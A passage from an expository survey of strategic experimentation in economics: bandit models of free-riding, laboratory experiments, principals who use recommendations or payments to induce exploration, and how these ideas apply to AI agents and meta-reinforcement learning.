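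In Bolton and Harris's model, payoffs fluctuate continuously, and beliefs move up and down in tiny steps. Hörner and colleagues show that efficient equilibria exist whenever payoffs have an informative component of this kind and agents can revise their choices often enough. If news comes only as occasional payments, full efficiency requires that a payment arriving at the belief where cooperating agents would stop not raise the belief above the point where a lone agent would stop. The five-agent example fails this test, since a payment at 0.270 raises the belief to about 0.65. Even so, agents in its best equilibrium stop at 0.399, well below the 0.450 of the symmetric Markov equilibrium.

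In Keller and colleagues' model, a single payment proves that the risky option is better, so agents can't use threats to make one another explore for longer. After a payment, everyone uses the risky option forever, whatever anyone did before, and without one, agents who have reached the belief at which a lone agent would stop were about to stop anyway. If agents act at separate moments, however close together, they don't explore past that belief in any equilibrium. Acting at separate moments also rules out the equilibria in which agents swap roles infinitely often, which exist only in continuous time.

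These results show that self-interested agents can cooperate, but not that they are likely to. Efficient equilibria exist alongside others in which each agent gets no more than it would alone, and the theory doesn't determine which one a group will reach. Hörner and colleagues report that when Hoelzemann and Klein tested Keller and colleagues' model in the laboratory, the subjects took turns instead of playing the equilibrium with the highest total payoff. Even that equilibrium is not fully efficient in the model.

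### When agents see choices but not results

In the models so far, all agents see one another's payoffs. In *Strategic Experimentation with Private Payoffs*, Renault, Solan and Vieille (2025) study two agents who take turns choosing, where each sees the other's choices but not the other's payoffs. As in Keller and colleagues' model, one success proves that the risky option is good, and an agent that has had a success keeps using it. So an agent that returns to the risky option may have succeeded, or it may still be experimenting.

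Suppose a trial costs 1. A good option pays 4 half the time, a bad one never pays, and the two are equally likely at the start. The safe option costs and pays nothing, and a payoff one round later counts half as much. If results are public, the first agent makes a trial. If it fails, the shared belief that the option is good falls from 1/2 to 1/3. This is below the agents' stopping belief of 0.4, so nobody tries again. A planner would order a second trial, because its stopping belief is about 0.31.

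With private results, the second agent doesn't know whether the first one failed. Its belief is still 1/2, so in one equilibrium of this game it makes a trial too, and the pair reaches the efficient number of trials. The first agent's next choice reveals its result. If the first agent uses the risky option again, the second concludes that the first succeeded and uses it too, but if the first goes back to the safe option, the second concludes that it failed.

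An agent that has failed could make another trial so that the other agent believes it succeeded and keeps experimenting. The first agent can then learn from the other's trials. Renault and colleagues calculate the lowest belief at which one extra trial is worthwhile if it leads the other agent to make one too. In the example this belief is about 0.38, slightly below the 0.4 at which a lone agent stops. The first agent's belief after a failure is 1/3, so the pretense isn't worthwhile. Like Bolton and Harris's effect, this one leads an agent to experiment because others will follow, but they follow because of what its choice appears to reveal, even when the trial itself has failed.

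The other agent takes into account that it may be facing a pretense. Even so, in every Nash equilibrium (a set of strategies from which no agent can profitably deviate alone), the agents try a bad option at least as many times as they would if results were public. They also always stop trying it eventually, so they can't mislead each other forever.

Agents can even experiment more than is efficient, because each may repeat trials that have already failed for the other. In the revised version of *Strategic experimentation with privately observed payoffs* (2026), Renault and colleagues prove that the number of trials of a bad option is at most twice the efficient number and no more than two below it. In the 2025 version, they had claimed that it never falls below the efficient number.

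These bounds apply when the starting belief is above the lone agent's stopping belief, and only to equilibria in which agents don't randomize and each takes a return to the safe option as a sign of failure. For some starting beliefs no such equilibrium exists, particularly when agents are very patient and a good option fails to pay on more than a small share of trials. In equilibria with randomization, the agents may stop earlier.

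### Agents that end before the benefit arrives

All the equilibria above depend on agents still collecting reward when later results come in. An agent is treated here as ending when its episode ends, even if the program keeps running.

An uncertain ending has the same effect as impatience. Suppose each agent ends at random, at an average rate q, and a successor with the full record replaces it. An agent that counts only its own rewards discounts the future at r + q instead of r. In the numerical example, if q is three times r, then μ rises from 1 to 4 and a lone agent's stopping belief rises from 1/3 to 4/9. Its successor has the same record and the same stopping belief, so it doesn't resume the trials. Starting from p = 1/2, the line of agents abandons a good option with probability 0.8 instead of 0.5. As q grows, the stopping belief approaches the myopic agent's 1/2. A planner that also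 counts its successors' rewards still discounts at r, so its stopping belief doesn't change.

An agent that is certain to end before anyone else's results can reach it has nothing to wait for, so free-riding doesn't explain why it doesn't explore. It takes the safe option for the same reason as the eleven myopic agents in the first section. A free-rider may start experimenting if the others stop or if it can no longer see their results, but an agent that is about to end will not.

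The encouragement effect disappears as well. A trial can still lead others to experiment, but an agent that has ended can't use what they find. Threats to stop experimenting don't work either, because an agent that has ended doesn't suffer when the others stop. A failed agent also has no reason to look successful.

Hiding failures can lead a successor to make extra trials, whether or not the first agent survives. A successor that sees which option its predecessor tried, but not how the trial went, has no reason to become more pessimistic after a failure, so it may make a trial that it would have skipped with a complete record. The extra trial can correct for too little exploration, as in the example with two agents, or waste effort by repeating a failure.

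## Do people experiment when others will learn from the result?

The theory in the last two sections mostly assumes that agents calculate correctly and care only about their own reward. People may do neither, so economists have studied how they choose in bandit problems in the laboratory. In most of these experiments, the explorer can benefit from what happens later, either by choosing again or by sharing in a partner's success. The closest test of whether people explore for a successor is one experiment in which the explorer finishes before the successor starts.

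### Two players and two periods

Boyce, Bruner and McKee (2009) report the simplest test of free-riding in *Be My Guinea Pig*. Their 52 student volunteers played 20 rounds in anonymous pairs. Each round had two periods, and in each period both players chose at the same time between a fixed sum and a lottery. The lottery was three draws, with replacement, from an urn of 100 red and blue balls in unknown proportions, and each red ball drawn paid $5. The urn stayed the same for both periods, and before the second period the players saw any draws that either of them had made. Each player was paid for one randomly chosen round.

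The fixed sum was $4, $8 or $12. A player offered $4 or $12 always had a partner offered $8, and each knew the other's sum. If every proportion of red balls is equally likely, the lottery pays $7.50 on average. A player offered $4 should therefore choose the lottery for its immediate reward, and a player offered $12 should refuse the lottery.

A player offered $8 gives up 50 cents in expected reward by taking the lottery, but good draws would show that the lottery is the better choice in the second period. Under the equal-likelihood assumption, this information is worth $1.25. A partner offered $12 will not take the lottery, so the player should try it. A partner offered $4 will take it anyway, and the player's own three draws would then add only about 14 cents' worth of information, so the player should take the $8 and watch the partner's draws.

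In theory, $8 players should always have taken the lottery with a $12 partner and never with a $4 partner. They took it 47 percent of the time with a $12 partner and 22 percent with a $4 partner. Wholly myopic players would have refused it in both cases, and players who valued information but ignored their partners would have accepted it in both. Boyce and colleagues conclude that players undervalued information but acted strategically given the value they placed on it.

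When only one player in a pair took the lottery in the first period, it was the predicted player at least 96 percent of the time. This is weaker evidence that players thought about their partners than the difference between 47 and 22 percent. Players offered $4 took the lottery 95 percent of the time and players offered $12 only 2 percent of the time, choices they could have made just by comparing their offers with $7.50. If the $8 players had ignored their partners and taken the lottery about a third of the time in both cases, the predicted player would still have been the one who took it in 96 or 97 percent of the pairs where only one player did.

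In *Strategic Experimentation in the Lab*, Boyce, Bruner and McKee (2016) again found too little experimentation, along with a significant strategic effect. They estimate that decision error and somewhat pessimistic starting beliefs explain the shortfall. They suggest that risk preferences and probability weighting (treating probabilities as larger or smaller than they are) were not responsible.

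### Sharing a risky option

Hoelzemann and Klein (2021), in *Bandits in the lab*, tested Keller and colleagues' model, in which a single payment from the risky option proves that it is good. Their 100 participants played six games in groups of two or three. The safe option paid 10 points per second. The risky option had an even chance of being good, in which case it paid 2,500 points about once every 100 seconds of use, or 25 points per second on average. Otherwise it paid nothing. Each game ended at a random time, after two minutes on average, and participants earned one Australian dollar per 100 points in one of the six games.

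All participants saw the choices and payoffs of everyone in their group. In half of the groups, the members' risky options were either all good or all bad, so members could learn about their own option from the others' results. In the other half, each member's option was good or bad independently, so the others' results were visible but uninformative. Comparing the two halves separates the effect of the information spillover from the effect of being in a group.

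With these payoffs, a lone self-interested agent stops experimenting when its belief that the risky option is good falls to 0.23. Members of a group with a shared option also stop at 0.23 in the equilibrium with the highest total payoff. In the Markov equilibria, they take turns instead, and at beliefs between 0.23 and about 0.35, at least one of them takes the safe option while another experiments. This is the free-riding range in the table.

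| | Pairs, shared option | Pairs, independent options | Threes, shared option | Threes, independent options |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Use of the risky option in the free-riding range | 51% | 78% | 51% | 78% |
| Time before the first payment with exactly one person experimenting | 63% | 20% | 50% | 8% |
| Cases in which a participant began with the risky option and switched at most once | 29% | 83% | 33% | 79% |
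| Average payoff in points | 1,236 | 1,031 | 1,420 | 981 |

Participants who shared an option experimented less, often left the experimenting to one person, and switched back and forth more. They also earned more, although the difference for pairs was just short of statistical significance.

Free-riding may not explain the whole difference. Participants who shared an option also used it less at more optimistic beliefs, where even a self-interested agent should always experiment (68 versus 90 percent in pairs, and 63 versus 93 percent in threes). Hoelzemann and Klein suggest that participants may have meant to free-ride in the right range of beliefs but misjudged where it was. In pairs, participants' behavior changed more between the two ranges when they shared an option, as that explanation requires. The researchers found no such effect in groups of three, so those participants may simply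 have experimented less whenever someone else could experiment.

Choices at beliefs below 0.23 are the most informative about altruism. A self-interested agent would have stopped experimenting by then, but the combined benefit to the group justifies continuing until the belief falls to 0.10 in pairs and 0.05 in threes. People who cared about their partners should therefore have experimented more when they shared an option. In the longest game, they experimented less. In threes, they experimented 33 percent of the time when they shared an option and 76 percent when they did not. In pairs, the figures were 51 and 66 percent, and the difference is only weakly significant. Hoelzemann and Klein take this as evidence against social preferences. They also find no encouragement effect, as the model predicts.

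Participants in both conditions kept using the risky option long after a self-interested agent would have stopped, and they did so most when nobody else could learn from it. If the study had not included groups with independent options, a researcher could easily have mistaken this extra experimentation for generosity.

### When a discovery pays everyone

In the experiments above, players gain only information from a partner's success, but in many teams they also gain a share of the reward. Von Essen, Huysentruyt and Miettinen (2020), in *Exploration in Teams and the Encouragement Effect*, studied this case with 430 participants, who played 32 rounds in pairs randomly rematched before each round. One of four closed chests contained a treasure, and if either player found it, both received its full value. The first player could open a chest for 300 points. The second player saw the choice and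 the result and could then open one for 200 points.

Suppose the treasure is worth 700 points. Each of the four chests is then worth 700/4 = 175 points on average to either player, which is less than it costs to open. But if the first player opens an empty chest, each of the remaining three is worth 233 points to the second player, who will then open one. By paying 300 points, the first player therefore gets two chances in four of winning 700 points, which is worth 350 points on average. A failure encourages the second player here because an empty chest makes the other chests more promising. In Keller and Rady's model, a success encourages others to experiment, while a failed trial makes the shared risky option less promising.

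A self-interested first player should open a chest when the treasure is worth 700 or 1,400 points, but not when it is worth 500 or 1,000. At 1,000 points, the second player will open a chest anyway, so the first should leave the search to the second. But first players actually opened a chest more often the larger the treasure was.

Some participants played a comparison game in which every chest contained a quarter of the treasure, so opening one had the same expected value as in the exploration game but revealed nothing. First players opened a chest in about 66 percent of rounds in the exploration game and 32 percent in the comparison game. Second players did so in 61 and 45 percent of rounds, respectively.

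In each session, only the highest-scoring first player and the highest-scoring second player in each game won a prize of $13.68. A contest like this can reward gambling, and only the exploration game let players gamble. However, von Essen and colleagues found similar overall differences in another experiment, where they paid 54 participants according to their points.

In Brütt's (2025) *How teams overcome free-riding in strategic experimentation*, a breakthrough also paid both members of a pair, 13 each. In each of two stages, each member chose an effort e between 0 and 1, at a cost of 2e². Some pairs worked on one project of unknown quality and others on separate projects. Some members saw their partner's effort and others didn't.

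In theory, members of a joint project should work less when their effort is visible. If both members see that hard work has failed, they become more pessimistic about the project and try less in the second stage. A self-interested member anticipates this and works less at the start. But in the experiment, people worked harder when their effort was visible. They also worked harder on joint projects than on separate ones.

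Brütt also asked participants what they believed. After failures they became more pessimistic, though less than Bayes' rule requires, and they expected their partners to do the same. Yet they didn't hold back. Brütt favors the explanation that people lead by example and so establish a norm of high effort. This needn't be altruistic, because people who get a partner to work harder also share in the partner's breakthrough.

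### When only the next generation benefits

Nakawake and Kobayashi (2024) removed the explorer's later benefit in *Exploring new technologies for the future generation*. Each participant had 50 trials with a virtual arrowhead and could use each trial either to work on its design or to hunt with it. Hunting earned points that depended on the arrowhead's length, width and other attributes, plus random noise. Working on the design improved later hunts but left fewer trials for hunting.

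The experiment had three conditions. In the "asocial" condition, participants had no successor. In the "unrepaid" condition, the first participant's final design became the starting design for an anonymous second participant, and the first gained nothing from the second's score. In the "repaid" condition, the design was passed on in the same way, but the first participant received a payment proportional to the second's score.

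Nakawake and Kobayashi use a simple model to predict what self-interested participants would do. Suppose each participant has one unit of time, and that spending a share t of it on design raises the rate of earning from hunting to 1 + 2t. The first participant then earns

(1 − t)(1 + 2t),

which is highest at t = 1/4. If the first participant also receives the second's earnings, the best choice is t = 3/4. The first participant's own earnings then fall from 1.125 to 0.625, while the second's rise from about 1.53 to 2.5. An unrepaid explorer who made this choice would be giving up 0.5 so that the successor could gain 0.97.

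Participants explored more than in the asocial condition only when they were repaid. Nakawake and Kobayashi conclude that people may not be inclined to pay for exploration solely to help future generations. Because repaid participants explored more, it is less likely that the others failed to see how they could help, though the payment itself may have drawn attention to the successor.

Still, the result doesn't rule out that participants cared slightly about their successors. In the example above, a participant who gave the successor's earnings a tenth of the weight of their own would raise t only from 0.25 to about 0.30, or about two extra design trials out of 50. An experiment could easily miss such a small difference. Each explorer had only one successor, so the experiment doesn't test whether people would explore more to benefit many successors.

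Circumstances may also affect how much people consider those who come after them. In earlier experiments that Nakawake and Kobayashi review, people often failed to cooperate with future generations unless they had institutions such as democratic voting, or the researchers encouraged them to take the later generation's perspective.

### Why people explored too little

Free-riding explains why people experiment less when they share a risky option, but it doesn't explain the result of the unrepaid condition. Participants in that condition had nothing to gain for themselves by exploring more, and apparently had no strong desire to do so for the benefit of others.

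People also tend to explore too little when they are alone. Hoelzemann and Klein cite an experiment by Hudja and Woods in which lone participants explored less than predicted in the same kind of bandit problem. The presence of other people may therefore not cause all of the shortfall in groups.

Random error accounts for part of it. If the right choice is always to explore, mistakes can only lower the rate of exploration, and if the right choice is never to explore, they can only raise it. But error alone doesn't explain the results of Boyce and colleagues' first experiment. An $8 player with evenly spread beliefs about the urn loses about 75 cents by choosing wrongly with a $12 partner and 36 cents with a $4 partner. People usually make costlier mistakes less often, but these players made the 75-cent mistake 53 percent of the time and the 36-cent mistake 22 percent.

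Pessimism can explain the difference. A player who expected 46 red balls instead of 50, and was otherwise about as uncertain, would have been right to take the $8 even with a $12 partner. The researchers hadn't told players how likely each proportion was, so some of the choices they counted as errors may have been sensible for players who were slightly pessimistic.

The evidence on whether risk aversion affects experimentation is mixed. Boyce and colleagues (2016) and Hoelzemann and Klein found no sign that it does. Brütt's review of experiments with lone participants cites one linking low exploration to risk aversion and another linking it to attitudes toward unknown odds. In Boyce and colleagues' urn game, a dislike of unknown odds would be hard to distinguish from pessimism about the urn.

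None of these experiments gives clear evidence that people explored for someone else's benefit. Von Essen and colleagues say that a model in which players make errors and have "other-regarding" preferences fits their data best, but this term includes more than kindness. The values they use to illustrate the fit give no weight to a partner's payoff when the player is ahead and a slightly negative weight when the player is behind. Such a player dislikes earning less than the partner but is otherwise indifferent to the partner's payoff.

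### From people to artificial agents

The percentages in these experiments don't apply to artificial agents. Many of the participants were students playing for small sums, and they brought their own habits and norms. How often an artificial agent explores depends on how it was built and trained. The human results show that exploring too little or too much does not by itself establish an agent's motive, and this applies equally to artificial agents.

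The experimental designs are more useful, since a researcher could run the same agent with no successor, with a successor, and with a reward that includes the successor's score. If the agent explores more only in the last case, the reward explains the difference. Another version could keep the record visible but make it irrelevant to the successor's task, like Hoelzemann and Klein's independent options. This would identify agents that explore just as much when nobody can benefit.

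The second condition, in which a participant gains nothing from a successor's score, is harder to create for an artificial agent. Nakawake and Kobayashi could create it by leaving the successor's score out of the participant's payment. An artificial agent may receive no reward for its successor's score during the test but still have learned to help successors because its earlier training rewarded it for their results.

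## How can a designer get reluctant agents to explore?

In Nakawake and Kobayashi's experiment, people explored more for a successor only when they received a share of the successor's earnings. Many designers can't arrange such payments. A restaurant review site, for example, has records of where thousands of diners ate and how they liked it, but it doesn't pay them or decide where they eat. Economists call such a designer a principal, which has the whole record and can send each agent a message but can't give orders. Research on incentivized exploration is about how a principal can get self-interested agents to try options they would otherwise avoid.

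Agents who see the whole record choose greedily and may never try the best option, so publishing it isn't enough. But a principal that withholds some of the record knows more than any one agent, so agents have a reason to listen to it. Kremer, Mansour and Perry (2014), in *Implementing the "Wisdom of the Crowd"*, worked out how a principal can best use this advantage. One of their examples is Waze, a navigation app that learns how fast a road is from the phones of drivers on it. Its president has said that Waze sometimes recommends a route because it has no information about it. This helps later drivers, but if Waze did it too often, drivers would stop following its directions.

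### A recommendation worth following

Suppose two arms have fixed but unknown rewards. Arm 1's reward is 0.7 with probability 0.75 and otherwise 0.1, which averages 0.55. Arm 2's reward is 1 or 0 with equal probability, which averages 0.5. Each agent chooses once. It knows these odds and its place in line, but it knows only what the principal tells it about earlier agents' choices and rewards.

The first agent takes arm 1. If the principal publishes the result, the second agent switches to arm 2 only if arm 1 yielded 0.1, which happens 25 percent of the time. If arm 1 yielded 0.7, no agent ever tries arm 2, even though it would have yielded 1 half the time. If the principal publishes nothing, the second agent knows no more than the first and also takes arm 1.

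The principal can instead commit to a policy and announce it in advance. It will recommend arm 2 to the second agent whenever arm 1 paid 0.1, and also with probability e when arm 1 paid 0.7, without saying which of the two happened. Following the recommendation gains the agent 0.5 − 0.1 = 0.4 on average in the first case and loses it 0.7 − 0.5 = 0.2 in the second. The agent therefore complies if

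0.25 × 0.4 ≥ e × 0.75 × 0.2,

which allows e to be as high as 2/3. The second agent then tries arm 2 with probability 0.25 + 0.75 × 2/3 = 0.75, three times as often as under full disclosure. At exactly 2/3 the agent is indifferent, so if it would take arm 1 in a tie, e has to be slightly lower.

Slivkins proves that no other way of sending messages leads to more exploration by the second agent in this kind of problem. More detailed messages wouldn't help, because the principal could replace any message with the name of the arm that the message would lead the agent to choose.

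The principal can complete the exploration with the third agent. Arm 2 is still untried only if arm 1 paid 0.7 and the principal recommended arm 1 again, which happens 25 percent of the time. The principal recommends arm 2 to the third agent in that case, and also whenever arm 2 has already paid 1. The third agent complies because, given the recommendation, there is a 60 percent chance that arm 2 has already paid 1. From then on, the principal knows both payoffs and recommends the better arm.

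| | Nothing disclosed | Full disclosure | Recommendations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability that one of the first three agents tries arm 2 | 0 | 25% | 100% |
| Second agent's expected reward | 0.55 | 0.65 | 0.55 |
| Third agent's expected reward | 0.55 | 0.6625 | 0.6875 |
| Each later agent's expected reward | 0.55 | 0.6625 | 0.775 |

The second agent earns what it would have earned with no information. Full disclosure would have raised its expected reward by 0.1, and the principal gives up this gain to get arm 2 tried more often. The total reward is higher than under full disclosure if there are at least four agents.

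Only the principal is trying to help later agents. Each agent takes an arm that looks at least as good as the other, given the information it has, and informs later agents only as a side effect.

### How quickly a principal can explore

In Kremer and colleagues' main model, payoffs are again fixed, but each can take any value in a continuous range. Under the best policy, the principal compares the first agent's payoff with a rising series of thresholds. If the payoff is below the first threshold, the principal recommends the other action to the second agent. If it is between the first and second thresholds, the principal waits for the third agent, and so on. The principal explores earlier after a low payoff because low payoffs make a recommendation to switch credible. The number of agents who take the worse action stays below a fixed limit however many agents arrive, so the average reward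 approaches what a planner in full control could achieve.

Exploration is easier when agents don't know their exact position in the sequence. In the example, suppose the second and third agents can't tell which comes first. The principal can then recommend arm 2 to the earlier one every time. On average that agent loses 0.05 by complying, but the later one gains 0.225 from following recommendations based on a known success, and neither knows which one it is. The drawback, Kremer and colleagues point out, is that agents then have a reason to spend effort finding out their position.

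In *Recommender Systems as Mechanisms for Social Learning*, Che and Hörner (2018) study how users learn together about a newly released product. Under the best policy, the recommender tells some users to try the product even though the evidence doesn't yet justify it, which Che and Hörner call "spamming." It does this very little just after the release and gradually more often later, then stops if its estimate of the product's quality falls low enough. It starts slowly because early on it has learned little that users don't know, so they have little reason to trust its recommendations. The first information comes from the recommender's own research and from users who would try the product anyway.

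Users explore faster under this policy than under full transparency, but more slowly than is ideal, according to Microsoft's *Optimal Design for Social Learning*, a summary of a talk by Hörner. Full transparency may be the best policy if users can choose when to receive a recommendation, or if the designer can't observe their costs.

### Hiding exploration among good advice

When payoffs are noisy, the principal needs many trials of each arm and must keep agents willing to follow its advice throughout. Slivkins describes a general method that hides a little exploration among many good recommendations. The principal first collects some trials of arm 1, which agents prefer anyway. In each later round, with a small probability ε, an ordinary bandit algorithm picks the recommendation. Otherwise the principal recommends the arm that looks best on the data from earlier exploration, and agents can't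 tell which kind of round they are in.

Let G be arm 2's expected lead over arm 1, given the principal's data. Agents comply if ε is less than a third of the average value of G, with negative values counted as zero. In the example above, this average is 0.25 × 0.4 = 0.1, so ε must be below 1/30. This limit is much stricter than the 2/3 found earlier because the rule has to work whatever the bandit algorithm recommends.

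Apart from the initial trials, the principal's regret is at most 1/ε times the regret the bandit algorithm incurs in its own rounds. With a good algorithm, regret therefore grows no faster with the number of agents than it would if agents obeyed, but it can be more than 30 times as large in this case. Slivkins calls this increase the "price of incentives", and it can be arbitrarily large for some starting beliefs.

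Posterior sampling avoids this multiplication. In each round, the principal works out how likely each possible set of payoffs is, draws one set at random according to these probabilities, and recommends the arm that is best in that set. It therefore often recommends an arm that is probably best, and sometimes one that only might be. *Incentivized Exploration via Filtered Posterior Sampling* (Kalvit, Slivkins and Gur, 2024) extends the method to agents with private preferences. The principal translates the sampled payoffs into a message with a fixed meaning, from which each agent can work out which arm is best for itself. The message can also include supporting information, which people often want before they follow a recommendation.

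Posterior sampling needs enough good data before it starts. The amount needed doesn't grow with the number of agents, and the principal can collect the data with another method or pay for it. Agents' reason to comply depends only on these initial data, so it holds even if earlier agents ignored the advice.

### Tasks with several steps

In some tasks, each choice determines which choices come next, as when a driver's turn determines which roads she can take. The principal may not know which plan would lead an agent to an unexplored situation, so it can't simply recommend that situation. It could treat every plan as a separate arm, but the number of plans grows exponentially with the number of situations and steps.

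*Exploration and Incentives in Reinforcement Learning* (Simchowitz and Slivkins, 2021) gets reluctant agents to explore with an algorithm called hidden hallucination. Agents arrive in long phases, and each sees a partial log of earlier attempts. In each phase, the algorithm picks one agent at random and shows it false, low rewards for every action in the log, while the other agents see true rewards. The chosen agent concludes that the familiar actions are poor and follows a plan that leads somewhere new.

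Agents know that the algorithm sometimes shows them a false log, but it does this so rarely that an agent who sees low rewards still believes they are probably real. The false rewards also have to be plausible, so the algorithm invents a whole environment consistent with where earlier actions led and takes the rewards from it.

This guarantees that agents eventually try every action in every situation they can reach, but it may take an extremely long time. The number of agents required grows exponentially with S × A × H, where S is the number of situations, A the number of actions and H the number of steps. If S, A and H are all 2 and agents believe that every reward is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1, the theorem requires about 400 million agents per phase. Each phase may add only one new combination of situation, action and step. Simchowitz and Slivkins describe their results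 as theoretical, though possibly practical for small enough problems.

### When recommendations can't work

A principal that can only send messages cannot get agents to try some arms. Suppose arm 1's lower payoff in the example were 0.51 instead of 0.1. Arm 1's payoff would then always exceed arm 2's average of 0.5, so no result from arm 1 could justify switching. The second agent would know this and ignore a recommendation of arm 2. Every later agent would know that no one before them had tried arm 2, so they would ignore the recommendation too. In general, a principal can get agents to try arm 2 only if some possible run of results from arm 1 would make arm 2 look better.

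With more than two options, trying one may make it possible to get agents to try another. In *Bayesian Exploration*, Mansour, Slivkins and colleagues (2016) call an action explorable if some policy that agents would follow recommends it with positive probability. Their procedure finds and tries all explorable actions, using what each trial reveals to get agents to try others.

They also let several agents act at once and affect one another, as drivers do when they all take the same quiet road. This matters if the principal isn't trying to benefit the agents. When agents act one at a time, a policy they are willing to follow can't leave them worse off on average than if they had no information, which is why the second agent in the example still earned 0.55. When several act together, the principal can leave them worse off in total than they would have been without it.

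### Paying agents to explore

A principal can also publish the whole record and pay agents to try what they would otherwise avoid. Shi, Xu and colleagues (2021), in *(Almost) Free Incentivized Exploration from Decentralized Learning Agents*, trace this approach to Frazier and co-authors (2014). In the example, if arm 1 yielded 0.7, a payment of 0.2 would get the second agent to try arm 2. If arm 1 yielded 0.1, no payment is needed, so the expected cost is 0.75 × 0.2 = 0.15. Payments can also get agents to try arms that no recommendation could get them to try.

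The principal can pay less by telling the second agent nothing. The agent then expects arm 1 to be better by only 0.05, so a payment of 0.05 is enough to make sure it tries arm 2. That is a third of the expected cost with a public record. Kremer and colleagues argue that a planner with money should spend all of it on the second agent and leave the policy for everyone else unchanged.

Agents who stay for many rounds are cheaper to influence, partly because they explore for their own later reward. In Shi and colleagues' model, a company wants to find the product that is best for its users on average, while each user wants to find a personal favorite. For the first half of the period, the company pays nothing and observes what users try. It then offers bonuses only for the trials it still needs. With enough users, the bonuses can cost close to nothing in total.

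Long-lived agents can also bargain, for example by refusing a bonus in the hope of a larger one. Shi and colleagues prevent this with a "take-or-ban" rule. The bonus equals the highest possible reward, and an agent who refuses it once is never offered another.

Payment isn't always available. Kalvit and colleagues note that it is often infeasible, impractical or unethical.

### What agents know and how they reason

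Recommendations work because agents lack information that the principal has, but agents may have their own sources, as when a driver hears a traffic report on the radio. *On Incentivized Exploration beyond Bayesianism and Full-Information* examines a case where action 1 gives a fixed reward between 0 and 1, and action 2 gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.4 and 0 otherwise. Each agent has a 50% chance of having seen the whole record, and the principal can't tell which agents have seen it.

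If action 1 gave a reward above 0.4, informed agents refuse to try action 2. A principal limited to recommendations every agent would accept must then always recommend action 1, and in 24 percent of cases it misses the better action. It does better if it tolerates refusals and occasionally recommends action 2 until an uninformed agent tries it. But if every agent sees the record, no policy can get them to try action 2.

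The paper therefore drops the assumption that agents follow any acceptable recommendation and assumes only that they avoid dominated actions. An action is dominated if some other action has at least as high an expected reward in every scenario consistent with what the agent knows, and a higher one in at least one. Agents may choose any undominated action for any reason, and the principal must design its messages so that they still explore.

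This is sometimes possible even when the first agent's choice is unpredictable. Suppose action 1 always pays 0.5 and action 2 pays a fixed amount between 0 and 1, so that both look equally good at first. If the first agent tries action 2, the principal tells the second agent what it paid. If the first agent takes action 1, the principal sends the second agent a random number between 0.5 and 1. The second agent can't tell whether a number in that range is real. Action 2 is better if the number is real and equally good on average if it isn't, so the second agent takes action 2.

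In other cases, agents with this much freedom may never explore. Suppose one of two actions gives a reward of 0.5 and the other gives nothing, but agents have no idea which. A third action is known to give 0.25. Staying with it is undominated, since either alternative might give nothing, so agents may choose it forever. Agents who followed acceptable advice would try one of the other two actions when asked, and everyone after them would know which one gives 0.5.

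Agents may also fail to reason as the theory assumes. The laboratory experiments in the previous section suggest that people may be somewhat pessimistic about untried options. Suppose agents in the worked example believe that arm 2 pays 1 with probability 0.45 instead of 0.5. A principal that knows this can still use e = 0.46 and get the second agent to try arm 2 almost 60 percent of the time. If it doesn't know and uses e = 2/3, an agent told to try arm 2 values arm 1 at 0.5 and arm 2 at 0.45, so it never complies. The principal then gets less exploration than if it had published the record, because even a pessimistic agent would switch after seeing that arm 1 paid 0.1. A cautious principal should therefore recommend exploration less often than the formula allows.

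Slivkins mentions that people may also not comply because they dislike being singled out for exploration or are reluctant to follow advice without evidence. As an alternative, Immorlica and co-authors proposed in 2020 to show each agent the actual results of a selected group of earlier agents. This requires weaker assumptions about how agents reason, but Kalvit and colleagues point out that its guarantee gets much worse as the number of arms grows.

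### Is selective disclosure acceptable?

Even if agents comply, they may object to how the principal treats them. The second agent in the example would have earned 0.1 more under full disclosure, and it gives this up for people it will never meet. *Do you trust recommendations?* (2018), a Toulouse School of Economics interview with Hörner, says his work with Che aims for systems that are better for everyone collectively, even if they put more strain on some individuals. An agent that doesn't know its place in line might accept such a system in advance, because when there are many agents it is more likely to benefit than to lose. That argument is less convincing when the stakes are high and the agent already knows it will lose.

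Kremer and colleagues describe a case in which an Israeli court ordered the government to disclose the results of child liver transplants in public hospitals. The evidence was far from statistically significant, but most parents then chose to have the operation abroad. Transplants in Israel virtually stopped, and so did the results that could have settled the question. Still, it is hard to argue that parents should not have seen the figures. Simchowitz and Slivkins use medicine as one of the settings to motivate their work, but hidden hallucination would be even harder to defend there, because it would mean showing some patients false results.

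For recommendations to get agents to explore, the agents must also trust the principal to follow its announced policy. Once the principal knows that arm 1 gave a reward of 0.7, it would like to recommend arm 2 every time. But if agents expected this, they would learn nothing from the recommendation and would take arm 1.

### When the agents are AI systems

This theory applies to AI when someone other than the principal decides what the agents pursue. One case is people who choose whether to follow an AI system's advice. Simchowitz and Slivkins give another, in which different owners send automated bidders to an advertising auction or trading programs to a stock exchange. Many of these programs participate rarely and so gain little from exploring, but the market's operator may want to encourage them to explore.

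A developer that sets its agents' objective can program them to try unfamiliar options, or include later agents' results in each agent's reward, so it doesn't need to persuade them to explore. It then faces an ordinary bandit problem. The incentive problem returns only if the agents' behavior after training doesn't match the objective the developer intended.

Selective disclosure is also less useful when agents can read the shared record themselves. An AI agent with open access to its predecessors' notes is like the fully informed agents above, whom no message could persuade. A company that runs many agents on the same platform could also pool the messages they receive and reconstruct much of what the principal is withholding. A platform that deals with such agents may have to pay for exploration instead.

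## When does training teach an agent to gather information for later episodes?

A developer can include results from later episodes in its agents' reward and let training determine whether and how the agents explore. Researchers have mostly tried this with an agent's own later attempts at the same task. Such training can lead an agent to explore or to avoid exploring.

### Reward that spans several episodes

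In reinforcement learning, an agent acts and receives reward, and an algorithm adjusts the agent's weights to make rewarded behavior more likely. In the standard form, an action is credited only with reward from the same episode. An agent that walks into a dead end in a maze therefore gets no credit for it, even if knowing about the dead end would help it in the next episode.

Meta-reinforcement learning, or meta-RL, trains an agent over many tasks so that it learns how to learn within a new one:

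1. The training program draws a task at random, such as one particular maze, and keeps it fixed for several episodes.
2. The agent starts each episode afresh but remembers what it did, saw and earned in the earlier ones.
3. The program adds up the reward from all these episodes.
4. The algorithm adjusts the weights to raise this total, and the program draws another task.

After training, the weights stay fixed. In a new maze, the agent adapts only through its memory.

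Jiang, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Meta-RL Induces Exploration in Language Agents*, use an objective that for three episodes amounts to

J = E[R₁ + γR₂ + γ²R₃].

Here R₁, R₂ and R₃ are the rewards from the three episodes, E is the average over tasks and chance, and γ is the discount factor from one episode to the next. At γ = 0, an action gets no credit for rewards in later episodes.

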